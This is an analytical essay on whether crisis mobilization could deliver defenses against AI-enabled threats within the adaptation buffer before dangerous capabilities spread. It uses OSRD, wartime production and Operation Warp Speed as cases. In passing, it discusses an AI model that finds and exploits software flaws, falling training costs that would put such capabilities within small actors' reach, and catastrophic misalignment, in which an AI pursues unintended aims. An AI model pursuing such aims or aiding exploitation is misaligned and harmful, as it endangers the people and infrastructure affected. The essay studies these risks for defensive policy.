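# Crisis mobilization and AI threats: how much faster defenses arrive once a danger is visible

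## The question and the terms it needs

Crisis mobilization is the rapid shift of money, staff, factories and legal authority toward a danger that a society has accepted as real. The usual examples are the Covid-19 vaccines of 2020, American war production after 1941 and Ukraine's drones after 2022. In ordinary times, a new defense, whether a vaccine, a weapon or safer software, takes years to go from idea to wide use. These episodes matter to the study of AI risk because some dangerous AI capabilities may spread within months of first appearing. A few months' warning might be enough if defenses arrive much faster once the threat is plain. Otherwise, societies will have to build the defenses in advance or find some way to hold the capability back for longer.

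### A capability in a few hands

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its unusually good security, for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic said that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while the frontier (the most capable models at a given moment) would probably advance a lot within months.

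By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and about 150 further organizations were joining. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, a review of the months after the announcement, concludes that the new models sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Meanwhile, other developers were releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), put these 4 to 7 months behind the frontier.

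### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer, a limited window in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was then director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. The buffer's length, written A below, is the time from the first demonstration of a dangerous capability at the frontier to its wide availability.

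Toner argues that how hard a policy is to enforce depends on its goal. A regulator who wants to follow the frontier can watch the handful of companies with the largest computing clusters, and can keep doing so as the frontier moves. Keeping a fixed capability out of reach, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid, is much harder because that capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Toner compares this with nuclear nonproliferation, which works reasonably well because a bomb takes a lot of highly enriched uranium, and enrichment takes specialized plants. If bomb designs kept needing less uranium at lower enrichment, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

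The mechanism behind the falling cost is simple enough to write down, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, did so before Toner's essay. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) computing operations, where f_h depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on how efficient the training methods are. Put together:

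p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. For a fixed investment i, performance rises. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, and it is why the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first. The investment needed for a fixed performance p also falls. This is the access effect, which lets smaller spenders reach the same capability soon afterward. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

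Recent estimates for training in general are steeper and much less certain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the research group Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Chips are also improving, with performance per dollar growing 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At these combined rates, a capability that costs $100 million in computation today would cost about $7 million in a year and $450,000 in two. The two-year figure is $11 million at the low end of Epoch's interval, which a well-funded company could afford, and under $20,000 at the high end, which a hobbyist could. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a similar range of threefold to sixtyfold. It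 adds that, if nothing stops the trend, a single consumer graphics chip will eventually be able to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and controls on computing power will then stop being workable.

A small group may gain less than these averages suggest, because some of the measured efficiency gains seem to grow with the size of the training run, according to Epoch AI. But distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps small groups. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. An attacker must also pay to run a model, and that price is falling too, by a factor of five to ten a year for a given benchmark score, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

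The buffer can also end suddenly. A company may publish the parameters of a capable model, or a thief may steal them, and later restrictions cannot recover them. Sources also disagree about when the buffer begins. Pilz and colleagues count from the developer's discovery of the capability, whereas *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) counts from the developer's disclosure to governments. If a company knows about a capability for three months before telling anyone, outside defenders have three months less to prepare than the first definition implies. Without rigorous testing, a developer may miss a capability that users then discover after release, which leaves effectively no buffer.

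Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, on top of economic and geopolitical turmoil. The argument also covers only misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

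In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They argue instead for resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They object that the know-how is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. They also think nonproliferation is brittle because it fails all at once when somebody leaks a model. They would put the main defenses downstream of the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether it is for marketing or phishing, but a mail filter or browser warning can still stop the phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly, since firms take decades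 to reorganize around a new technology. In a 2026 essay for the same institute, they say this slowness does not hold back misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

Relying on resilience is difficult because defenders mostly adopt new technology more slowly than attackers do. In a 2025 interview on *The Cognitive Revolution*, Helen Toner pointed out that a disaffected teenager can start using a new model much sooner than thousands of infrastructure operators can overhaul very old code. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and they describe the US government's record on resilience so far as underwhelming. They therefore disagree with Toner less in practice than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Toner would slow the spread of AI capabilities a little and use the time to prepare defenses,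 while Kapoor and Narayanan would put nearly all the effort into the defenses themselves. Both positions depend on how quickly defenses can reach the people who need them.

"Defense" can refer to several kinds of measure. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates measures that make a harmful use of AI harder, measures that keep the use from doing harm, and measures that limit the damage afterwards. Against phishing, a company might hide its staff's contact details, train the staff to spot false messages, and plant misleading documents among the real ones in case a thief gets in. All of these take time to put in place. The paper also distinguishes proactive adaptation, which anticipates a risk, from reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears. Crisis mobilization relies heavily on reactive adaptation.

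### Four stages and one condition

A defender's time divides into four stages. The last column follows a single software flaw through them.

| Stage | Begins with | Ends when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag (R) | The first evidence of the threat | Those able to order a response accept the threat as real | The software's maker believes the report |
| Decision lag (D) | That acceptance | Money, orders and legal authority are in place | Managers assign engineers and a budget |
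| Build time (B) | The order | A first useful quantity of a working defense exists | A tested patch is ready |
| Uptake time (U) | That first quantity | Enough people or organizations have protection | Most hospitals and utilities run the patched version |

The defense arrives in time if

R + D + B + U ≤ A

with R counted from the same demonstration that starts the buffer. A good forecast can give defenders a head start, so that some or all of R is over before the demonstration happens. Toner treats better forecasting as a way to lengthen the buffer itself; with the start of A pinned to the demonstration, the same benefit appears as a smaller R. Groundwork, meaning the research, factories, contracts and plans that existed beforehand, shortens the later stages in much the same way.

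The sum assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. Stages often overlap, as when a government pays a factory to start production before the tests are finished, and the total time is then less than the sum. How much protection counts as "enough" is also a judgment. If an attacker needs only one unpatched hospital, U may have to run until nearly every hospital has installed the patch.

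A defense can miss the deadline without disaster following. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, between the time separating consequential AI advances and the time society needs to respond to each. Its caution that existing restrictions may already cover the new behavior applies here too. An attacker may also need months to prepare after obtaining a model. But a single thief or hostile state can obtain a capability well before it is widely available, and a defense that meets the deadline will still be too late for that attacker.

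Emergency budgets, waived procedures and priority orders all come from people who already believe in the threat. A crisis can therefore shorten D, B and U, but only after R has run its course. Suppose the crisis divides the three later stages, taken together, by a factor k. The condition becomes R + (D + B + U)/k ≤ A, and so the necessary speed-up, as long as R is less than A, is

k ≥ (D + B + U) / (A − R)

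In an invented example, the buffer is 12 months and a defense would normally take 36 months, with 6 for the decision, 18 for building and 12 for uptake.

| Recognition lag | Time left in the buffer | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 4× |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6× |
| 9 months | 3 months | 12× |
| 11 months | 1 month | 36× |
| 12 months | none | no speed-up is enough |

If recognizing a threat takes nine months instead of six, the speed-up required of everyone responsible for the later stages doubles, and past a certain point no amount of urgency can make up the lost time. The case for relying on crisis mobilization therefore depends on how much the later stages shorten once a threat is visible, and on how soon the people who can give the orders accept that there is a threat.

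### Measuring how much a crisis saves

The compression ratio measures how much a crisis shortens a stage or programme. It is the normal duration divided by the duration in the crisis. The crisis duration is usually easy to find, but there is rarely a single right choice for the normal one. Suppose a crisis programme delivers a working defense in 12 months. Past programmes of the same kind took 10 years on average, the fastest took 4 years, and the planners of this one originally scheduled 18 months. The compression ratio can correctly be given as 10 against the average, 4 against the fastest or 1.5 against the plan.

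The three baselines answer different questions. The average includes programmes that were waiting for money or had no urgency, so a ratio of 10 partly reflects how slowly programmes move in normal times. The fastest past programme gives a better idea of what the technology allows, although it may have had an easier problem or have been a crisis programme itself. Comparison with the plan shows whether urgency got the programme finished ahead of schedule. But a plan drawn up after the alarm already reflects that urgency, so a ratio of 1.5 would leave out most of the time saved.

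The starting points must also match. The ten years for an ordinary programme may include early research. If the crisis team inherited that research and its 12 months start with the order, part of the tenfold "compression" comes from groundwork done in peacetime. We should not expect the same compression for a defense that lacks such groundwork.

A high compression ratio for one stage can also shorten the total time by much less. In the invented example with the 12-month buffer, suppose build time falls tenfold, from 18 months to under 2, while decision and uptake stay at their normal pace. The three stages after recognition then take about 20 months instead of 36, a combined compression ratio of 1.8. Even if recognition takes no time, the defense arrives after the buffer has run out.

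## Three positions on what past crises show

People who study past crises draw three lessons about how fast a threatened society can move. Some think defenses take years in peacetime mainly because nobody is in a hurry, so peacetime schedules are a poor guide to how fast a frightened government could act. Others agree that the wartime and pandemic programmes were fast, but credit the speed to years of earlier research, purchases and planning. A third group worries that even a very fast response may start too late.

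The three positions lead to different advice. If urgency is the main reason defenses arrive quickly, a government can wait until a threat is clear and then spend heavily. If work done before the crisis matters more, waiting uses up the time for preparation. If responses tend to start late, money might do the most good when spent on better warning or on agreeing beforehand what evidence will trigger action.

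Nobody seems to have made the full argument from past crises to defense against AI. The analysts with evidence on tanks, missiles and vaccines are mostly concerned with the next war or pandemic. Writers on AI occasionally mention Covid-19, usually as an example of ignored warnings. Anyone defending one of the three positions has to combine the work of several authors, each of whom made only part of the argument.

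### Slow because nobody was in a hurry

Much of a peacetime programme is spent waiting. A research team finishes one experiment, then waits for funding to run the next. A manufacturer doesn't buy machines until a customer signs a contract, and the customer doesn't sign until the tests are over. If a defense took ten years and seven of those were spent waiting like this, the ten years mainly reflect low demand for it.

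*Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026), a briefing on Ukraine's wartime adaptation, makes the boldest claim of this kind, that development that would normally take years now takes weeks or even days. Developers hear directly from units at the front, and a state platform called Brave1 connects them with the military and cuts delays. But the weeks and days seem to describe rounds of improvement to a design. Phachulia also praises a long-range drone that struck a Russian radar about 1,800 kilometers from the border, and that drone took Ukraine a few years to develop.

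Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute offers some support for the premise, though they would dislike the conclusion. They complain that decades of accumulating veto points and procedures have made it hard for the American government to act. If that is why a defense takes years, a government that bypasses the procedures should get it much sooner. But Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair ordinary policymaking. They treat bypassing normal governance as one sign of an "extraordinary" intervention, and they want a high bar for such interventions.

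The argument also depends on people reacting once they see the danger. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, argues that they will. By late 2023, while AI was still fairly harmless, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit and Congress had held hearings. Barnett contrasts this response with the many stories about AI catastrophe that assume an "inattentive humanity" that misses the warning signs. Barnett expected rules to get stricter as the systems got stronger, and gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

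Barnett's forecast is about regulation, and a government can write a rule without training hospital technicians. He does not discuss how fast physical or technical defenses reach the people who need them. Governments can also reverse their response, as President Trump did when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### How urgency saves time

*The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, by the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2021), gives the best account of the mechanism. Economists usually ask how much research a society should pay for and whether markets will supply it. In a crisis, the aim narrows to ending the crisis, and losses mount while people wait. Gross and Sampat describe these losses as asymmetric, because spending too much on research often does less damage than spending too little. Nobody can calculate the right amount in advance, so it is safer to overshoot.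 Duplicate projects that would look wasteful in an ordinary year may be worth funding in a crisis.

Their main case is the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that ran American civilian war research in the Second World War. According to *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021), the engineer Vannevar Bush and a few colleagues warned President Roosevelt on June 14, 1940, the day Paris fell, that the country was unprepared for a modern war. Thirteen days later Roosevelt created the committee that grew into OSRD. Its budget grew from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $142.5 million in the third, and it contributed to radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb.

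OSRD's atomic project is an example of overlapping the steps. Normally engineers finish the laboratory work, build a small pilot plant, learn from its faults and only then design the full-sized one. Because they feared a German bomb, the Americans started pilot plants while the laboratory research was still going on, and designed and built the huge production plants before they had learned much from the pilot plants. The historian James Baxter called this "a telescoping of stages". It saves months if the early guesses are good, but if they are bad, engineers have to tear out expensive equipment.

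The same project tried several approaches at once. By late 1941 the bottleneck was material for a bomb, and the scientists had five possible ways of making it: three methods of separating the right kind of uranium and two kinds of reactor that would produce plutonium. OSRD planned pilot plants for all five. Two of the methods had failed by early 1943, so a programme that picked one method at random would have had a two-in-five chance of picking a failure. Experts do not always choose better than chance. Bush and others thought chemical synthesis the most promising route to large quantities of penicillin, but it failed during the war, and the supply came from scaling up natural production, which the government had also backed. Three independent attempts, each with an even chance of success, have a seven-in-eight chance of producing at least one success, though the chance is lower if they share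 a weakness.

At-risk production means building the factory before anyone knows whether the product works. Gross and Sampat point out that economists' prevailing models do not cover when to do this, how much capacity to build or for how many candidates. A rough rule is easy enough to derive, though. Let F be the cost of the factory, m the months saved by building it early, V the cost to society of each month's delay, and s the chance that the product works. If it works, society needed the factory anyway and gains mV. If it fails, F is gone. Building early therefore pays when

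s × m × V > (1 − s) × F, or s > F / (F + mV)

Suppose a $500 million factory, built before a product is proven, would save 12 months if the product works and be wasted if it fails. If funders think each month of delay costs $1 billion, building early is worthwhile at any chance of success above 4%. If they think each month costs only $10 million, the product needs an 81% chance. The two cases differ only in how seriously funders take the threat. This is probably the clearest reason why a visible danger speeds things up and a danger that only specialists believe in does not.

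OSRD also saved time on procedure. Contractors almost always started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would renew them if the work was good. Bush often let companies keep the patents so that they would cooperate. Critics called the agency an end run around established channels. Bush later agreed, but said that nothing else would have worked quickly on an adequate scale. The shortcuts also included testing treatments on prisoners whom researchers had deliberately infected, which raised ethical objections even at the time.

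Finally, a crisis programme can get people and materials ahead of other programmes. OSRD handled draft deferments for its technical staff and paid generous overheads, so that universities and firms would lend their best people. It chose contractors for speed, with little concern for cost or for spreading the work around. But giving a programme priority mostly moves shortages elsewhere, and research outside the war effort suffered. A government can prioritize one programme, or perhaps several, but the advantage shrinks as more of them need the same engineers.

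### Speed that earlier work paid for

Gross and Sampat stress that OSRD mostly had to use science that already existed, so they do not conclude that urgency is enough. OSRD's leaders thought the time for basic research was before a crisis, and one of them, James Conant, wrote that they had to work with "the basic knowledge at hand". The atomic project was an exception because OSRD paid for basic work on fission, but physicists had discovered fission before the war. Covid-19 vaccines likewise drew on earlier research into messenger RNA.

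OSRD's malaria programme is a difficulty for the view that urgency accounts for most of the speed. It ran during the same war and coordinated the testing of thousands of compounds, but its main discovery, chloroquine, came too late for use in the war. Gross and Sampat call both this programme and the synthetic penicillin effort nominal failures during the crisis itself. They also list as an open question whether there are failed crisis programmes to learn from. The question matters because people remember the crises that ended with a famous invention, and averaging over only those will make urgency look more powerful than it is.

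Defense analysts have argued most strongly for preparing before a crisis. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), finds that American mobilization for World War II took several years, although planners and industrialists had expected it to take 18 months. The government had most of the new munitions plants built and running before the country entered the war. Hacker argues that planning in the 1920s and 1930s shortened the process, even though the plans were far from perfect and Roosevelt set them aside. Officers had worked out which goods would matter and where supplies would run short. They had also paid for manufacturing studies and for "educational orders", small contracts that taught a company to make a weapon.

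In *Arsenal in Transition*, a companion study of the car industry, Wanek (2026) notes that no car company was making military equipment before 1939. The industry was highly skilled at mass production but was still short of suitable plants and tools. Wanek concludes that readiness depends less on making weapons today than on being able to scale up quickly later. That ability costs money in advance, and Wanek considers the $131 million proposed for a reserve network of civilian manufacturers too little to make a lasting difference.

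Others reach similar conclusions from more recent cases. Loidolt's *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (2025) attributes the uneven growth of American missile output after 2022 to purchases made before the invasion, but does not say such purchases are sufficient. *Before the Balloon Goes Up* (2024), from George Mason University's Baroni Center, examines four episodes from the Second World War to Ukraine and recommends a national mobilization strategy before the next big war.

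Groundwork mostly supplies what money cannot buy quickly, such as workers who have done the job before or a supplier who still makes the part. Its obvious weakness is that someone has to guess what to prepare for. Hacker concedes that the United States is often wrong about where and when it will fight next, but thinks a plan for the wrong war is still better than none. Gross and Sampat say the most important open question is whether there is any reliable way to choose which fields to fund before an unpredictable emergency. None of these authors extends the argument to AI threats.

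### The same programme with and without a crisis

A simple schedule shows how the effects of urgency and groundwork get tangled up. Suppose a new defense needs 6 months of design, 12 of testing, 12 to build a factory and 6 to roll out. In sequence that makes 36 months. If the factory goes up during testing, only the longer of the two counts, and the total is

design + the longer of (testing, factory) + rollout

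The table applies one change after another.

| Change | Design | Testing | Factory | Rollout | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in sequence | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| Testing and factory overlap | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Urgency halves design and rollout | 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| Earlier research halves testing | 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| The factory is also ready in advance | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

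Halving the 12-month testing time and having a factory ready when testing ends would together save six months. Either change alone would save nothing, because production can't start until both the testing and the factory are finished. A country with excellent laboratories but no plants may therefore get much less from its laboratories in a crisis than it expects.

In the order of the table, the crisis seems to have saved 18 months and the groundwork only 6. In the opposite order, the programme first gets its research and factory in peacetime and takes 18 months, with 6 each for design, testing and rollout. A crisis then halves design and rollout, which cuts the total to 12 months, so in this order the groundwork saved 18 months and the crisis 6.

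Both accounts are correct. Either one alone would have cut the programme from 36 months to 18. Together they cut it to 12, because the savings partly overlap: if the factory already exists, there is no construction to run alongside testing. A historian who knows only that a programme took 12 months instead of the normal 36 cannot tell how much of the time saved was due to the emergency. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement between those who credit urgency and those who credit groundwork. The practical question is what happens to a defense that has only one of the two.

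### A fast response that starts too late

The fastest schedule in the table takes 12 months from the start of work. If work starts six months after the first evidence of the threat because people were slow to believe it, the defense arrives in month 18. A programme without the earlier research and the factory would also deliver in month 18 if it started at the first evidence.

Toner favors using the adaptation buffer to prepare, but acknowledges that this plan could fail. Somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and the capability would then be widespread before anyone had time to prepare. Toner wants several large projects urgently under way. Many of the suggested measures are groundwork in the defense analysts' sense, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and facilities that could scale up a vaccine. A buffer can also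 begin before most governments notice the threat. Toner thought in early 2025 that the buffer for one biological threat had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

OSRD is a somewhat reassuring precedent for Toner's worry about several threats arriving at once. In *Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2022) describe it as many moonshots managed centrally, and suggest that this model may suit crises that create several urgent problems. They add that Covid-19 created dozens of problems that might have benefited from coordinated research, and that the vaccine programme was the most successful part of the response. But OSRD took time to grow from eight members into an agency of nearly 1,500 people, and in 2021 they knew of no standby agency that could do the same job.

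The AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting very rapid AI progress, uses the pandemic to argue against waiting for proof. Narayanan and Kapoor had classed catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, as a speculative risk because nobody knows whether the risk is above zero. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply, draws on a column from March 3, 2020, in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. The "growthers" extended the curve of infections and foresaw a global pandemic. The "base-raters" thought that most alarming curves flatten out and that the world rarely changes so fast. The AI Futures Project argues that, in hindsight, governments should have acted on the best guess available, since certainty might have come too late.

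One could reply by picking other cases, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which the group itself raises. It answers that people should weigh the odds and the stakes as usual, without treating deep uncertainty as a reason to assume safety. That seems right, though general, and the break-even rule for the early factory makes it more specific. A cheap preparation is worth starting even when there is only a small chance of a very damaging threat, but an expensive one that shuts down useful activity needs better evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept much of this, since they want stronger justification for precautions that restrict people who have done no harm, while measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders help whatever the source of the danger. They also warn that a government that neglects resilience may have to resort to restrictions that are more burdensome and less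 effective.

Neither the AI Futures Project nor Krakovna (2020) says much about how quickly anyone could deploy a defense after the alarm. Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* asks whether gradual progress in AI would really give society time to react. Krakovna is worried because many governments used neither their experience of earlier epidemics nor the clear warnings they had in February 2020. Both pieces support the claim that recognition can be slow, but they give no grounds for thinking that the later stages will be slow too.

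### Where the positions part

Five disagreements decide how much comfort anyone should take from past crises.

1. How much of the speed did the crisis itself create? Total durations cannot settle this, as the schedule shows. It helps more to compare programmes that had the same urgency and different groundwork, which is what Loidolt does with missiles and what the malaria programme and the atomic bomb allow in a rougher way. The opposite comparison, with equal groundwork and unequal urgency, would be just as useful and is harder to find.

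2. Which steps have a minimum duration? Money removes waiting, but it does not make concrete set or an immune system respond on command. In the schedule, nothing that happens to design or rollout can bring the total below the 6 months of testing. Someone who thinks most steps are waiting in disguise will expect a very short minimum, and someone who has tried to restart a missile line will not. Software has no factory to wait for, so its minimum may be much lower, at least up to the point where somebody has to install it in a working hospital.

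3. Does the attacker speed up too? A virus evolves, but it does not read the defenders' plans. Human enemies adapt on purpose, and Phachulia reports that in Ukraine the other side rapidly counters every innovation. Suppose a defense takes three months to field and the enemy defeats it after two months of use, whereupon the defenders start again. They have protection for two months in every five. If both sides become twice as fast, the cycle shrinks to two and a half months, with one month of protection, and the share is the same. AI could help the defenders break out of this if they had better models than the attackers. Toner thinks that could work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as only one part of a defense.

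4. Does visibility reliably bring action? Barnett's examples from 2023 suggest that governments do respond to AI before it has done much harm. The AI Futures Project lists problems that people could see for decades and still let grow, among them climate change, antibiotic resistance and the American federal debt. Those build up slowly, so they may be a poor guide to a sudden attack. On the other hand, a sudden attack does not suspend politics. Hacker finds that domestic disputes created significant obstacles even after a direct attack on the United States, and advises planners not to assume that an emergency will clear them away.

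5. Will AI threats show themselves in time? Barnett expects capabilities to grow continuously and noticeably over years, long enough for researchers to demonstrate dangers and for regulators to adjust. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous growth but thinks it could become extremely fast once AI systems improve themselves, which in 2025 it put two to ten years away. A curve can be smooth and still leave a parliament no time to meet. It also matters whether the people watching have the power to order a response.

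## Operation Warp Speed: what the crisis sped up and what was already done

Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to develop, make and deliver Covid-19 vaccines, is probably the most cited example of a fast defense. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed it while it was running. For its report *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), GAO asked all six vaccine companies in the programme which steps of ordinary vaccine development they had kept and which they had changed.

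### From the genome to broad coverage

Vaccine developers began work as soon as Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, well before most governments treated the outbreak as an emergency.

| Date | Event | Months since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Scientists publish the genome | 0 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 2 |
| May 15 | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed | 4 |
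| July 27 | Moderna and Pfizer start their large final trials | 6.5 |
| December 11 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use | 11 |
| December 14 | The first Americans outside trials get a shot | 11 |
| March 27, 2021 | 91.7 million Americans have had at least one dose | 14.5 |
| August 2 | 70% of American adults have had at least one dose | 18.5 |
| August 23 | The FDA grants Pfizer's vaccine a full license | 19.5 |

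Developers usually expect a new vaccine to take ten years or more. The best-known earlier record was the mumps vaccine, which took 57 months. Maurice Hilleman, a virologist at the drug company Merck, took the virus from his daughter's throat in March 1963, and the vaccine was licensed in December 1967. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 11 months, which is about 11 times as fast as the ten-year norm and about 5 times as fast as the mumps vaccine.

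These comparisons slightly overstate the speedup for the Covid-19 vaccines, because they compare the time to an emergency authorization with the time to a full license. Pfizer's vaccine was fully licensed over 19 months after the genome was published, which lowers the ratios to about 6 and 3. The higher ratios are the right measure of how much sooner people had protection, since the vaccine worked just as well before it was fully licensed, while the lower ones better measure how much faster the whole process went.

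### How the companies saved time

A vaccine normally goes through its tests in sequence. Phase 1 checks safety, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for side effects and early signs of effectiveness in dozens to hundreds of people, and phase 3 tests the vaccine on a much larger group. Two companies told GAO that they work in this order partly to limit their losses, because each phase costs more than the one before and they like to see the results of one before paying for the next. In 2020 the U.S. government was willing to bear much of the loss, and delay had become enormously harmful.

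Overlapping the trials saved months. All five companies that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1, and they kept following the phase 1 volunteers during the later trials. They also shortened the gaps between phases. One company said it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it took three weeks.

Animal studies are supposed to show that a vaccine is reasonably safe before it is tested in people. At least half of the companies started phase 1 before completing some of these studies and ran them alongside the human trials, with some still going on in January 2021. The risk was lower because the companies often had data from other vaccines built on the same platform, meaning the same basic technology with a different viral ingredient. One company had more than ten earlier animal toxicology studies on its platform,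 none of which showed a safety problem, and concluded that it didn't need a separate one for Covid-19. The FDA accepted this kind of reasoning in its June 2020 guidance. All six companies said that earlier experience with their platforms had helped with steps they would normally repeat for each vaccine.

Another company saved time by not looking for the smallest dose that worked. It picked a dose that people tolerated and that was most likely to protect them, accepting that it might be larger than necessary. That was a sensible gamble during testing, but a larger dose uses more of the active ingredient, which soon became scarce.

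The expensive part was making vaccines before they were approved. By January 2021 five of the six companies were manufacturing at commercial scale, though only two had an authorized vaccine. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of the vaccine contracts and rollout, the government's awards between March and November 2020 had an estimated value of $12.8 billion and covered an initial 600 million doses. Most companies were paid as they reached milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorized their vaccines. The government could cancel if a vaccine failed, and Moderna's contract limited stop-work periods to 30 days instead of the usual 90. AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi received initial production awards totaling $4.6 billion and still had no U.S. authorization in late March 2021. But the full $12.8 billion was less than 1% of the more than $2 trillion in emergency relief that Congress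 approved in March 2020.

Under the Defense Production Act, a federal agency can also give a contract a priority rating, which obliges the supplier to fill that order before unrated ones. Officials had put such ratings on 18 supply contracts by December 2020. They also sped up visas for foreign technicians and sent the military to collect equipment. Paul Mango, a former deputy chief of staff at the health department, told the trade publication Fierce Pharma about a Swiss producer that offered to ship 2,000-liter vats in six weeks. General Gus Perna, who ran the programme's logistics, said that aircraft would be there the next day.

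The pandemic itself also shortened the trials. A phase 3 vaccine trial compares how many people fall ill in the vaccinated group and in a group that receives a placebo, so it cannot finish until enough of them have fallen ill. If N people receive the placebo and a fraction r of them get the disease each month, the time needed to collect n cases is

T = n / (N × r)

Pfizer's trial had two groups of about equal size. In the placebo group, 162 people fell ill, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95%. At a tenth of the infection rate, the trial would have needed ten times as long, or ten times as many volunteers, to record 162 cases in the placebo group.

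### The steps nobody skipped

GAO concluded that the six companies had generally followed traditional practice with some adaptations. All six tested their vaccines in animals, including by exposing vaccinated animals to the virus. They also gave the vaccines to a small number of people before moving on to thousands. The first two authorizations rested on phase 3 trials that showed about 95% efficacy. For four of the six companies, however, GAO's rating of how far the vaccine had progressed relied partly on information it could not confirm from documents.

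The FDA accepted a shorter safety record than usual. An ordinary license application typically includes at least six months of follow-up after the last dose. The two emergency authorizations relied on a median of two months, on the grounds that most side effects appear within six weeks. The trials continued after authorization.

Money could do little to shorten the remaining time. A typical participant needed two doses three or four weeks apart and then the two months of observation, about 12 weeks in total. Phase 3 took about 20 weeks from its first volunteer to authorization, so even perfect organization could have saved only about eight weeks unless the FDA had accepted even less evidence.

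A slower trial would also have missed some risks. In the first weeks of use, about 11 people per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine had a severe allergic reaction. At that rate, a trial that gives 20,000 people one dose each would have an average of 0.2 cases, so there would probably be none however long it ran. In April 2021, American health agencies recommended pausing Janssen's one-dose vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot. Regulators had to learn about harms this rare from mass vaccination, so a system for detecting them is part of the defense.

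### Too few doses

The programme had promised 300 million doses, and by January 31, 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million. Sources disagree on the deadline. GAO describes the goal as 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, while Fierce Pharma says all 300 million were due by the end of 2020 and that the effort produced barely 100 million. Some of the difference between 63.7 and 100 million may be doses that had not yet passed quality checks. At the launch, the programme's chief scientist, Moncef Slaoui, had spoken of "a few hundred million" doses by the end of the year. According to WGCU (2021), a Florida public radio station, he later said that this was just the project's stated goal and that manufacturing trouble was to be expected.

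Experts told GAO that most of the world's vaccine plants were already busy before the pandemic, so companies had to build new capacity or take it from other products. Plants that could put vaccine into sterile vials were especially scarce. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that were usually ready to ship within a week, because manufacturers worldwide wanted the same supplies at once.

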